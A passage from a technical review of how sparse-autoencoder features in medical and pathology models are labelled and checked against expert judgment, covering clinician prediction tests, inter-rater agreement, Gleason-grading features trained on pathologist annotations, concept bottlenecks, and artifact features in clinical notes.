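The more serious problem is that the first question favors accounts that sound like clinical concepts, and the labels are written in that language. When Yeo and colleagues removed the labels and descriptions, GPT-4o preferred the feature-based accounts in 24 cases and the measurement-based ones in 23, compared with 33 and 15 before. Adding an unlabeled summary of how each feature behaves across patients changed the split to 31 and 19. In another variant, a language model grouped the 75 measurements into concepts for each patient separately, without an SAE. These accounts beat the labeled features by 39 to 11.

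So most of the advantage came from the words. Yeo and colleagues point out that the labels draw on evidence from many patients, which a fresh summary of one patient can't do. That helps if the labels are right, but the comparison doesn't penalize a fluent label that is wrong. Giving each feature another feature's label, as Chen did with automated judges, would test this directly. Yeo and colleagues also removed the labels only when GPT-4o was the judge. Its choices hardly agreed with the clinicians' on individual patients, so the clinicians might have reacted differently.

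### Using labels to predict activity

In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) asked experts to use labels. They studied medical search, in which a model turns a question and each passage in a library into lists of numbers, then returns the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. Their main SAE represents each list with 64 active features out of 3,072. A small medical language model wrote a topic, a short description and some keywords for each feature, based on the five passages and five questions that activated the feature most and two passages that didn't activate it.

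Five medical experts each read the descriptions of 30 features, along with one passage per feature. Half of the passages activated their feature. The experts rated how likely activation was on a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". Their average ratings predicted activation with an AUROC of 0.92 and a correlation of 0.81, and were correct for 27 of the 30 passages.

This is better evidence than a rating, because a plausible label that doesn't fit the feature would lead to wrong predictions. But 30 predictions leave a wide margin of error. The exact 95% interval runs from the lowest true accuracy $p_L$ at which 27 or more correct answers would still happen 2.5% of the time, to the highest true accuracy $p_U$ at which 27 or fewer would:

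$$\sum_{k=27}^{30}\binom{30}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{30-k}=0.025 \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{27}\binom{30}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{30-k}=0.025$$

The solutions are about 73% and 98%. At the low end, roughly one prediction in four would be wrong.

The experts missed three of the 15 active passages and made no other errors. The labels may have been slightly too narrow, whereas those for MAIRA-2 tended to be too broad. One of Bouchacourt and Brison's examples shows how a narrow label could cause a miss. A question about how kidney stones affect quality of life activates a feature labeled "pandemic impact". The feature may respond to the impact of health problems in general, but someone who read only the label wouldn't expect it to be active on kidney stones.

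The experts raised no false alarms in 15 tries, but this is weak evidence that their false-alarm rate is low. If they wrongly expected activation on 5% of inactive passages, they would still have a 46% chance of making no false alarms. With 64 of 3,072 features active on each passage, the average feature is active on about 2% of passages. At that rate, a reader who identified 80% of the active passages and wrongly expected activation on 5% of the inactive ones would be right only about a quarter of the time when they expected activation.

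The choice of features matters even more. Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 at random from the 60 features with the highest automated scores, which would be about 2% of the features in their main SAE. The result shows that the best-scoring labels make sense to doctors as well as to a language model, but it is almost no evidence about the other 98%. Across a much larger set of features, the automated predictions had an average correlation of only 0.44 with the truth on text from the training collection, and 0.23 to 0.33 on five other collections. These figures aren't directly comparable with the experts' 0.81, because the experts rated only high-scoring features and their ratings were averaged.

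Averaging also makes the result better than one doctor would achieve. If five people guess independently and each is right 75% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. The test counted a passage as active only if the feature was among the passage's 20 strongest, so it left out weaker activations, as the MAIRA-2 test did.

### Pathologists and image features

In pathology studies, experts mostly judge whether the images that activate a feature have something in common, or name what they share. *Histoscope* describes a tool for inspecting the features of a tissue image model and reports a blinded study in which two pathologists judged panels for features from bowel tissue. The tool had labeled each feature as having one meaning or several, based on whether the feature was selective for one diagnostic class.

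| Tool's verdict | Features | Pathologists judged to have one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| One meaning | 50 | 50 |
| Several meanings | 38 | 32 |

The pathologists disagreed with most of the tool's "several meanings" classifications, mainly because the features captured a form of tissue that appears in more than one diagnostic class. For example, a hypothetical feature for dense inflammation would be active in both cancerous and harmless tissue. A pathologist would recognize the inflammation, but a measure based on diagnoses would classify the feature as a mixture. The hospital event categories had the same problem.

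However, the pathologists accepted 82 of these 88 features, or 93%. (*Histoscope* gives 82% as the overall share, which presumably includes other panels.) When raters accept nearly everything, we need to know how often they would accept a panel with no real feature behind it. In Shen's test on clinical trial documents, one in five random directions got a name that passed. It is probably at least as easy to find something in common among tissue images, since patches from the same kind of tissue tend to look alike. The pathologists may be right about all 82 features, but confirming that would require also showing them panels from random directions.

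In *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025), pathologists named the features themselves. For each feature, they saw the ten patches that activated it most out of 20,000, half from tumors and half from normal tissue. The names therefore use pathologists' vocabulary, and their review helped identify some features as artifacts in a collection of prostate biopsies. But outliers among the ten strongest patches can mislead pathologists as well as language models.

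In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues showed pathologists generated images as well as each feature's strongest patches. Their SAE covers 32 types of cancer and has about 10,000 features that are active on more than one patch in a thousand. In each series of generated images, one feature became steadily more active while the others stayed fixed. When the "lymphocyte" feature rose, for example, the tissue filled with lymphocytes, a type of immune cell. The images help because ten patches of tumor can share many properties, and only one of those properties may activate the feature.

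They report that the pathologists confirmed that the features correspond to recognizable and clinically meaningful forms of tissue. Their description of this step gives examples but not the share of features that passed. One example is described as "Gland with colloid, muscle and stroma", which names three kinds of tissue, so a feature can be recognizable without having a single meaning. The generated images also depend on the generator. If it has learned that lymphocytes usually come with scarring, it may add scarring whether or not the feature represents it. When Meissen and colleagues gave an automated labeler pairs of generated cancer images, the labels got worse, though a pathologist may be better at ignoring such side effects.

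### How much experts can agree

If experts disagree about a concept, no label for it can agree with all of them. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, measured how this limit changes as categories get finer. Some of the computer-generated tissue pictures from their study, described earlier, form a grid called an activation atlas. Each picture matches a set of the model's activations, and similar pictures sit side by side. Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, chose a tissue or cancer type for each picture, with the option to say they were unsure. They didn't see any labels, so this tested whether the pictures mean the same thing to different experts.

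The kappa was 0.82 for four broad kinds of cancer, including melanoma and sarcoma. It fell to 0.59 when the pathologists also had to separate colon cancer from rectal cancer, which look much alike under a microscope, and it was 0.11 with 11 specific cancers. These raters couldn't confirm the label of a rectal cancer feature from the pictures, even if the feature were perfectly accurate.

Some disagreement between experts comes from the images they are shown, not from the categories. The same four pathologists reached a kappa of 0.75 on real images of nine tissue types, 0.58 on atlas pictures of them, and only 0.31 on pictures generated to represent each class as strongly as possible. Researchers who show experts artificial images therefore need to know how well the experts agree on real ones.

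Doctors also disagree about ordinary clinical findings. *CheXthought* (2026) collected 47,297 readings of 22,712 chest X-rays by doctors at different levels of training. Agreement between readers (kappa) was 0.70 for fractures and 0.60 for lung lesions. Across all findings, qualified radiologists agreed with each other more (0.735) than second-year trainees did (0.503), so the ceiling on agreement depends on the choice of raters.

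Having more raters raises the ceiling if their disagreements are independent. If two raters agree with a kappa of $\kappa$, the average of $n$ raters would have an expected correlation with the average of another $n$ of roughly

$$R_n = \frac{n\kappa}{1+(n-1)\kappa}$$

Reaching $R_n = 0.8$, which is a reasonable target, takes about $4(1-\kappa)/\kappa$ raters.

| What the raters judged | Kappa | Raters needed |
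|---|---|---|
| Nine tissue types, real images | 0.75 | 2 |
| Fractures on chest X-rays | 0.70 | 2 |
| Lung lesions on chest X-rays | 0.60 | 3 |
| Nine tissue types, atlas pictures | 0.58 | 3 |
| Intensive care labels, pair that agreed most | 0.47 | 5 |
| Intensive care labels, pair that agreed least | 0.11 | 33 |
| Eleven cancers, atlas pictures | 0.11 | 33 |

The formula is only a rough guide, since the studies used different versions of kappa. It also assumes that the raters are judging the same thing. If half of them apply the trial definition of cardiogenic shock and the other half the bedside definition, adding raters will give a more precise average of two different concepts. Hiring 33 pathologists to classify generated pictures would be pointless, because when agreement is that low, the pictures probably don't show what distinguishes the cancers.

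### A better study

A study that avoided these problems would start with a random sample of all features, including those with low automated scores and those the pipeline left unlabeled. A sample of about 100 features would estimate the share of good labels to within 10 percentage points, compared with 18 points for a sample of 30. Researchers could take equal numbers from the top, middle and bottom of the automated scores, then weight the results by the size of each group. Comparing the groups would also show whether the automated scores reliably identify good labels.

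The clinicians would then predict feature activity on patients whose data was not used to write the labels. For a "cardiogenic shock" feature, the active cases should range from weak to strong activation, and the inactive ones should include patients with other kinds of shock and random patients. The researchers need the random patients to work out how often a prediction would be right in practice.

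Some of the labels should be decoys. Clinicians could pick the true label from five, as the AI judge did in Wesp and colleagues' study, but with decoys from the same organ system so that recognizing the body part isn't enough. In a rating study, decoys would also show how readily clinicians accept anything that sounds medical. If real labels averaged 4.2 and decoys 3.8, most of the 4.2 would come from that readiness. The researchers should also run some random directions through the labeling pipeline and mix them in with the real features.

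Blinding is easier to arrange, and radiology offers a good example. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), 17 specialists from ten institutions checked labels that a language model had extracted from X-ray reports. The labels described images rather than model features, but the same set-up would work for features. Three specialists reviewed each X-ray study independently and in random order, without seeing the original report or each other's answers. No specialist could review more than 300 studies, so no one person's habits could dominate the results.

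Two parts of that design would need to change for features. The radiologists saw the proposed labels from the start, which risks anchoring their judgments. Clinicians could instead write down what a feature's active cases have in common before seeing its label. The radiologists were also told to choose "Agree Mostly" for a label that was merely plausible. Clinicians should be able to answer that the evidence is insufficient. With that option, those who rated "Cardiogenic Shock" could have distinguished a wrong diagnosis from one that the measurements don't establish.

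If five clinicians each judge 20 cases for each of 100 features, they make 10,000 predictions. At half a minute each, that takes about 83 hours, or 17 hours per clinician. This is about twice as many judgments as the 17 radiologists could have made under their limit, so it is demanding but feasible. If that is too much, it would be better to use fewer cases per feature than fewer features, because the main uncertainty is how much the features differ.

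Even a perfect score would show only that a label is accurate. The earlier "shock of any type" label could be accurate without matching a concept clinicians use. To test for a match, the researchers could give clinicians the active cases without a label, mixed with similar inactive ones, and ask them to group the patients they would manage the same way. If the clinicians split the "shock of any type" patients by cause, the feature doesn't match their concept.

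## Training features to follow expert annotations

Asking clinicians about labels can expose a bad feature but can't improve it. Researchers can also change how they train the SAE, so that its features are closer to practitioners' concepts before anyone labels the features. One way is to train the SAE on text from the field. The other, which takes far more expert time, is to train the features to predict experts' annotations of the data.

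### Training on medical text

A general-purpose SAE has to spread its features over many subjects, so it may have few for medicine. Making the SAE bigger improves coverage only slowly. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) mentions a model that could list every London borough, although an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

SAEs trained on about 195,000 medical questions and answers explained about 15% to 20% more of the variation in two Gemma-2 language models' activations than GemmaScope, a public collection of general-purpose SAEs for the same models. The variation that the medical SAEs left unexplained was also harder to predict with a linear formula, which suggests that they missed fewer systematic features.

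The features look more medical too. O'Neill and colleagues list features for infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur, both with an F1 of 1.00, and for the hair cells of the inner ear, with an F1 of 0.91. Their list for GemmaScope includes features for the word "often", forms of the verb "get", and the articles "a" and "an". These examples are hand-picked. The medical list also has features for negation and for words that introduce an exception, so training on medical text doesn't eliminate grammatical features.

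One medical feature has the label "Lapse Feature" and an F1 of 0.97. It is active on passages about prolapse of the mitral valve, where a heart valve bulges backwards, and prolapse of the uterus. Cardiologists treat the first and gynecologists the second, and doctors don't usually group these patients together. The feature may follow the letters "lapse", or it may represent the general idea of an organ slipping out of place. Testing it on passages with "relapse" or "time lapse", and on descriptions of a prolapse that never use the word, would help to distinguish these two explanations. The F1 score doesn't distinguish them because O'Neill and colleagues tested the label only against random inactive passages.

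About 94% of the examples came from a single collection of medical entrance exam questions, which are written very differently from hospital notes. The features could therefore change meaning on those notes, as Dorrell's GPT-2 features did on computer code.

Instead of training a new SAE, researchers can extend an existing one. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, left a general SAE unchanged and trained a second, small SAE with 1,024 features on its errors. If $\hat{x}$ is the general SAE's reconstruction of the activations $x$, the small SAE learns to rebuild $x - \hat{x}$ on text from the chosen field, and the two outputs are added together:

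$$x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}$$

The small SAE raised the share of variance explained from 0.57 to 0.72 on chemistry text and from 0.46 to 0.73 on Russian text, and hardly changed it on general text. Retraining the whole SAE on United Nations debates instead raised the share explained there to 0.85, against 0.77 with the small SAE, but lowered it on general text from 0.72 to 0.52. The small SAE lets a hospital keep the existing features and their labels unchanged. However, adding 1,024 new features to the general SAE and training only those did just as well on the debates, with slightly more features active. The field-specific text and the extra features therefore probably matter more than the particular method.

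A rare disease may have too little text for either approach. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes a method that can start from a small set of examples. It searches the model's original training text for similar passages and retrains a general SAE on them.

Medical text makes medical features more likely, but none of these methods favors a feature for cardiogenic shock over one for the word "shock".

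### Disagreement as a training target

Annotations can supply that missing information, but experts often disagree about where a concept is present. For *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (2025), Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues collected annotations for 1,015 cores (small round samples of prostate tissue). Three pathologists annotated each core, outlining nine kinds of structure, such as cribriform glands.

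Agreement between readers varied widely, with an average kappa of 0.61 for well-formed individual glands, 0.50 for poorly formed ones, 0.18 for compressed glands, and about 0.15 for single cells. Comedonecrosis, dead cells in the middle of a nest of tumor, was among the rarest structures. For it and three other structures, 88% to 95% of the marked area had a mark from only one reader.

The usual solution is a majority vote, but this erases rare opinions. Suppose 10% of all pathologists would call a certain kind of gland glomeruloid, meaning that it resembles the filtering units of the kidney. With three random readers, at least two will use that name only 2.8% of the time:

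$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

If the training target is instead the share of readers who used the name, the target averages 10% over many such glands, as it should. The target for any one gland is still crude, because with three readers it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

Mittmann and colleagues trained networks to outline these structures, using either shares or majority votes as targets. They converted the output to Gleason patterns and measured its overlap with the pathologists' outlines using the Dice score, which is F1 calculated on pixels. The average score across classes was 0.63 for the network trained on shares and 0.17 for the one trained on majority votes. The majority-vote training also left out 14% of the tissue because no structure had a majority there. Both kinds of target worked about equally well when the network learned the three Gleason patterns directly,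 probably because pathologists agree on those much more.

If pathologists use different cut-offs for a "large" cribriform gland, the share mixes their definitions. Each core also came with its Gleason grade for guidance. The pathologists could choose structures from a different pattern, but seeing the grade may have made their outlines agree more with it and with each other.

### From readers' marks to named features

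Zafeiriou and colleagues used these outlines to name SAE features. They first trained an ordinary SAE on UNI2-h, a model for tissue images, using 4,048 biopsy slides from one center and no annotations. The SAE's 2,048 features describe tissue in squares about 32 micrometers wide.

They then trained it further on 812 of the annotated cores. For each square and each of the nine structures, the system had to predict the share of the three readers who had marked it. It made the prediction from the SAE's features, but each feature had to pass through a gate, one per structure, which training could open or close. There were 18,432 gates, and nearly all started open. The quantity that training minimized was

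$$\mathcal{L} = U_{\text{cores}} + U_{\text{biopsies}} + 4\,B + 3\,\frac{\text{expected number of open gates}}{9 \times 2048}$$

The two $U$ terms are the shares of variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct, on the cores and on the original biopsies. They keep the SAE good at reconstruction, its original task, during the new training. $B$ is the average prediction error, where the error for a predicted share $p$ and an actual share $q$ is $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$. This is smallest when $p=q$, so if two of three readers marked a square, the best prediction is 2/3, and predicting 1 gives a larger error. The last term adds a penalty for every open gate, so a feature keeps its gate only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

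A feature received a structure's name if its gate for that structure was open at the end of training. Three of the nine structures had too few squares with marks from at least two readers, which left six. Of the 2,048 features, 69 received names. Some have more than one, mainly names of Gleason pattern 5 structures, which readers often marked in the same place. These structures are cords (thin rows of tumor cells), solid groups and comedonecrosis.

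Zafeiriou and colleagues find a structure in new tissue by adding up the activity of the features named for it in each square. They tested this on cores whose readers had played no part in that version of the training, and counted a structure as present if at least two of three readers had marked it.

| Structure (Gleason pattern) | Named features | AUROC | Range over seven runs | Features that fit their own structure best |
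|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed glands (3) | 16 | 0.921 | 0.919–0.924 | 16 |
| Cribriform glands (4) | 24 | 0.899 | 0.898–0.900 | 20 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands (4) | 17 | 0.759 | 0.759–0.763 | 10 |
| Cords (5) | 15 | 0.949 | 0.947–0.950 | 14 |
| Solid groups (5) | 12 | 0.943 | 0.938–0.946 | 3 |
| Comedonecrosis (5) | 5 | 0.719 | 0.719–0.860 | 1 |

The last column is based on which structure was most overrepresented in the readers' annotations where each named feature was active. For well-formed glands, cords and cribriform glands, it was nearly always the structure in the feature's name. For solid groups it was usually a different one, even though the AUROC was 0.943. The AUROC compares squares that contain solid groups with all other squares, most of which contain normal tissue or lower-grade cancer, so a feature for pattern 5 in general would also score well. A pathologist could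 therefore trust the solid-group map to find aggressive cancer, but not to tell solid groups from cords.

The result for comedonecrosis is weak and unstable (95% interval 0.62 to 0.81), which is unsurprising for a structure that most readers didn't agree on.

Four of the seven runs started from the same SAE, and three started from separately trained SAEs, which learn partly different features. Five of the six scores still varied by less than 0.01. This shows that the annotations can produce an equally accurate map from different sets of features, but not that the same features appeared each time.

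The cribriform features also worked on biopsies from another hospital without retraining, with an AUROC of 0.849 for finding patches with cribriform glands. The AUROC was 0.789 for separating cribriform glands from other forms of pattern 4, using only patches that contained pattern 4. A neural network trained directly on the same annotations scored 0.822 and 0.746. The test covered only 21 patients, and the interval for 0.849 runs from 0.72 to 0.98, so the features and the network are effectively tied. That is still a good result, since a sum of a few features is much easier to inspect than a network.

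Differences between scanners caused more trouble. Zafeiriou and colleagues tested a separate network that grades the cancer from the SAE's features on 323 biopsies, each scanned on three machines. Its agreement with one pathologist (weighted kappa) was about 0.80 on two scanners but 0.66 on the third. The named features also made up a smaller share of the activity in tumor tissue on that scanner, 0.31 versus 0.38 on the others. Agreement fell at least as much for a similar grading network that used UNI2-h's activations directly, so the problem probably starts before the SAE.

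Editing the features may remove some of these scanner effects. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, trained a classifier to tell from SAE features which of two scanners had produced an image of the same prostate tissue. They set the features it relied on most to zero, then predicted whether the cancer would return. This made the predictions more robust to differences in how images were prepared or scanned. How many features to remove depended on whether the images came from a familiar source, so a hospital would need to work out the number for itself.

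### Removing the named features

The grading network takes all 2,048 features as input, so it could ignore the 69 named ones. Zafeiriou and colleagues tested this by setting the named features for one Gleason pattern to zero and counting how many squares the network still assigned to that pattern. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features, each with the same number of features and a similar frequency of activity.

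| Gleason pattern | Features removed | Change in calls, 506 slides | Change in calls, 100 slides | Range for random sets, 100 slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.6% | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −48.7% | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −89.9% | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The network clearly depends on the named features. Removing any of the random sets had a much smaller effect, even for pattern 4. But the comparison isn't completely fair, because the random sets matched the named features in how often they were active, not in how strongly. The 69 named features are 3.4% of the total but carry about 42% of the activity in tumor tissue, so removing a random set may have taken away much less of the input. Removing unnamed features that are just as active in tumors would be a stricter test of whether the network needs these particular structures or only a strong signal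 that a tumor is present.

About half of the pattern 4 calls survived. Zafeiriou and colleagues note that pattern 4 covers the widest variety of tissue and that one of its forms, glomeruloid glands, had too few annotations to get named features. They conclude that part of the network's evidence for pattern 4 is in unnamed features.

The training method probably contributed too. Because training penalizes every open gate, two features that carry the same evidence about a gland are unlikely to both keep their gates. The one that loses its gate stays in the SAE without a name, and the grading network can still use it. The named features for poorly formed glands were also fairly inaccurate, with an AUROC of 0.759, so they may miss many of these glands. Removing them alone eliminated 33% of pattern 4 calls, and removing the cribriform features eliminated 32%. Removing both sets eliminated less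 than the sum, partly because they share seven features.

Removing features can also push the network towards a different wrong answer. Without the features for well-formed glands, it labeled 52% more squares as pattern 4 and 19% more as pattern 5. This makes medical sense, since well-formed glands distinguish pattern 3 from the higher patterns. But a pathologist who removed these features from a slide to test a pattern 3 grade would see the network predict a more aggressive cancer, and might mistake this for a finding.

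### What supervision proves

In the Gleason study, the features match the pathologists' concepts because Zafeiriou and colleagues trained them to. The training changed the SAE itself, not just which features were named. The study shows that features can be made to match practitioners' concepts and that a competitive grading network will then use them. It provides no evidence that the features of an ordinary SAE match these concepts.

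Zafeiriou and colleagues don't report how well the 2,048 features matched the six structures before the extra training. They could measure this with little extra compute by keeping the original SAE fixed, training only the gates, and computing the same AUROCs. If cribriform glands still scored about 0.90, the ordinary SAE would already contain the concept, spread over a few features. If the score fell to 0.70, most of the match would be due to the extra training on annotations.

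In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) do compare the two, though on a much simpler problem. They trained an SAE on GPT-2's activations for questions about invented people, then reserved one feature for each of six relations, such as a person's city of birth. In a second round, they trained each reserved feature to represent its relation and left 10,000 others free to represent everything else. Swapping one reserved feature for another changed the model's answer as intended in 94.8% of cases. In an ordinary SAE, no feature stood out for any of the six relations, and the score was zero on a measure of how much more the best feature reveals about a relation than the next best.

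Yang and colleagues say that the one-to-one match comes from the supervised training and doesn't necessarily reflect how the model organizes the information. But their result does show that a simple encoder can extract the information from the activations. Similarly, in the Gleason study, a simple classifier that Zafeiriou and colleagues trained on UNI2-h's activations detected pattern 5 about as well as the named features on cores from the annotated collection.

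One way to test how much a good match proves would be to train features for a category that no pathologist uses, such as glands slightly wider than they are tall. If these features matched their category as well as the trained features match cribriform glands, a high AUROC would be little evidence that cribriform glands are a natural unit for the model. This would matter to someone who hopes to learn from the features how the model itself divides up tissue, but hardly to a pathologist who only wants a reliable map of cribriform glands.

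The other 1,979 features are still unnamed, and identifying what they represent requires automated labels or expert review, as with any SAE.

### Making the model go through the concepts

A concept bottleneck model enforces the match more strictly because it first predicts the experts' concepts and then bases its final answer only on those predictions. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that grades arthritis on knee X-rays. It predicts ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and calculates the grade from them. Its average error was 0.42, slightly lower than the 0.44 of an ordinary model. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artifact can correct that finding, and the grade changes accordingly.

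Koh and colleagues also looked for the ten findings in the ordinary model, using a linear classifier much like the one behind a CAV. The average error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 in the bottleneck models. So an ordinary model doesn't necessarily represent a profession's concepts accurately enough for a classifier to find them afterwards, and training on the concepts can help.

But the concepts in a bottleneck can also fail to match their names. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, repeated the knee experiment with only one finding in the bottleneck at a time. The table shows the error in the grade when the bottleneck contains one of the ten findings and when it contains all ten.

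| How the grade was predicted | One finding | All ten findings |
|---|---|---|
| From the radiologists' own findings | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| From findings the model learned before it learned to grade | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| From findings the model learned while it learned to grade | 0.44 | 0.42 |

A single finding, even one a radiologist has recorded correctly, is a weak predictor of the grade. Yet the model that learned both tasks together graded almost as well from one finding as from ten. Its score for that finding must have contained extra information about the grade, which researchers call leakage. A radiologist who took the score to measure only bone spurs would be mistaken, because it also partly reflects the grade.

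The Gleason features should be less prone to leakage, because the loss used to name them includes the readers' marks but no grades. Some leakage may still have come through the readers, who saw each core's grade before they marked it. Innani and colleagues recommend using ablation to test pathology models for leakage, and reporting how uncertain each concept's prediction is.

Researchers can limit leakage by passing only a yes or no for each concept, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes, but the model then loses everything the list of concepts leaves out. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that such lists are nearly always incomplete and that accurate models therefore need some leakage. In the Gleason case, a strict bottleneck with the six named structures could not correctly represent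 glomeruloid glands. The model would have to misgrade them or label them as another structure, perhaps cribriform glands.

Mittmann and colleagues' own network, GleasonXAI, is close to a bottleneck. It predicts the structures that the pathologists outlined, and a fixed table converts each structure to its Gleason pattern. It outlined the patterns slightly better than a network trained on them directly (a Dice score of 0.713 compared with 0.691). However, it almost never ranked comedonecrosis or the other rarest structures as most likely, even though pathologists need to report comedonecrosis because it affects the patient's outlook.

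Zafeiriou and colleagues kept the unnamed features available to the grading network so that it wouldn't lose evidence nobody had annotated. As a result, correcting a named feature only partly controls the grade. Koh and colleagues had described this problem for models that use concepts alongside the raw image, where changing a concept doesn't remove the same evidence from the image. If a pathologist decides that a gland isn't cribriform and sets the cribriform features to zero, the network may still call it pattern 4, and the named features won't explain why.

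## Judgments without a matching feature, and features without a matching concept

Zafeiriou and colleagues trained their SAE with pathologists' outlines, but still had no named features for glomeruloid glands and no names for most of the SAE's features. Both gaps also occur in SAEs trained without annotations. *Glyph* applies SAEs to models of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, using data from 41,628 patients. Kidney specialists stage chronic kidney disease by how well the kidneys filter the blood and how much protein leaks into the urine. The SAEs had features for poor filtration but no single feature for protein loss. Heavy protein loss was spread over several features that mainly track low levels of the protein albumin in the blood. Liver disease and malnutrition also lower albumin, so a specialist can't tell from those features whether the kidneys are leaking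 protein.

### What a short label leaves out

A missing diagnosis is at least easy to describe. Much of what experts judge doesn't fit into a short phrase.

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein began interviewing fire commanders about how they choose between options under time pressure. Mostly they didn't compare options. They recognized a fire as a familiar type, and from that they knew which goals were realistic, which signs to watch, what should happen next, and which action usually works. In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant's crew sprayed water on a fire in a kitchen. "Kitchen fire" was a reasonable label for what they could see, but the fire didn't die down as it should have, and the living room was hotter and quieter than a kitchen fire would explain. The lieutenant couldn't say what was wrong but ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the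 main fire was in the basement.

Change over time is one thing labels tend to lose. Suppose one patient's lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, falls from 4 to 2 over six hours, and another's rises from 2 to 4. A "raised lactate" feature may reach the same peak in both records. Anyone who scores a record by the feature's highest activity, as Shen did with trial documents, would give the same value to the patient who is recovering and the one who is getting worse. (The features that Yeo and colleagues trained on intensive care data are tied to particular hours, which helps.)

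Labels also lose relations between signs. A systolic blood pressure of 110 is reassuring in an untreated patient but worrying in one who needs three drugs to maintain it. An SAE might represent the second patient with one feature for normal blood pressure and another for the drugs. Both labels would be right, but unless the SAE also has a feature for the combination, the reader would have to work out that the combination is worrying.

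The lieutenant also reacted to something that failed to happen. Models that predict the next word or the next hospital event could likewise represent a missing response to treatment. But labels are usually based on what a feature's active passages have in common, and an absence is hard to spot in ten short excerpts. Labels based on a feature's effect on the output, like those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, may work better here because they describe what the model predicts next.

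*What Clinicians Want* (2019) surveyed clinicians about what they need from explanations and translated those needs into technical properties that researchers could aim for. SAE labeling starts from the model's features instead, and nobody asks beforehand whether a clinician would need to know what a feature tracks.

Klein and colleagues developed an interview technique, the critical decision method, that could supply the missing concepts. An interviewer and an expert go through one difficult incident several times. They first settle the order of events, then find the points where the expert could have acted differently, then discuss what the expert noticed, expected and considered at each one. Interviews with intensive care doctors might produce the concept "not responding to treatment" and moments in real records where the doctors would apply it. Researchers could use those moments as examples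 for a CAV, and moments from similar patients who were responding as counterexamples. Experts who know how a case ended may wrongly remember having expected it, so other doctors should mark fresh records without seeing the outcome.

Operators who watch instruments make the same kind of judgment. Suppose the level in a chemical plant's tank rises slowly while the outflow valve reads open. Both readings are within limits, so features for either would get unremarkable labels. The operator's concept is the mismatch between the two readings, which suggests a stuck valve or a faulty sensor. If the plant's log records only the alarm that followed, operators would need to go back and mark when the mismatch began before features could be tested against this concept. A weather forecaster who distrusts a forecast because the morning cloud is clearing too late is also judging a mismatch.

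A model may no longer represent an expert's concept in a recognizable form by the time it makes its decision. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. If the concept was present in half the positions, 50% is no better than guessing. The model may have dropped the concept or merged it into something more useful for choosing a move. Either way, an SAE trained on a deep layer is less likely to have a feature that a chess coach would recognize, even though the deep layers are closer to the model's choice of move.

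### Features that follow the paperwork

Some features match no clinical concept because they respond to how hospitals write and store notes. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) studies models that read the discharge notes of intensive care patients and predict who will die within 30 days of leaving the hospital. Such a model may learn from section headers, list markers or the placeholders that replace names and dates to protect privacy. These can correlate with death in one hospital's records without reflecting anything about the patient's physical condition.

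Mu and Chen trained SAEs with 8,192 features on two clinical language models. A small commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, described each feature from its ten strongest passages and classified whether it was an artifact and whether it was related to mortality. They ran this three times and counted a feature as an artifact only if all three runs flagged it, which excluded about half of those flagged at least once. They then subtracted the artifact features' contributions from the activations while training the rest of the model to predict deaths. For comparison, they also deleted the artifacts from the notes.

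| Model and layer | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, artifacts deleted from the notes | AUROC, artifact features removed (TopK SAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 |

Removing the features worked better than editing the notes in all four cases, and better than ordinary training in three. The gains are small, and each model was trained only once, so some of the difference could be luck. With another kind of SAE, the last model got slightly worse. F1 rose in every case at a fixed cut-off of 0.5, but when Mu and Chen chose the best cut-off for each model, none of their eight comparisons showed a significant improvement. Removing an equal number of "mortality-related" features made predictions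 worse, which is better evidence that the artifact labels mean something.

No clinician checked the labels, and some of the remaining features also seem to reflect paperwork. Of the features that Mu and Chen list as pushing predictions towards death, the one with the largest effect is active on "soft" abdomens with normal bowel sounds, a healthy finding, but its diagnosis code is for abnormal bowel sounds. Another feature on the list represents improvement after treatment.

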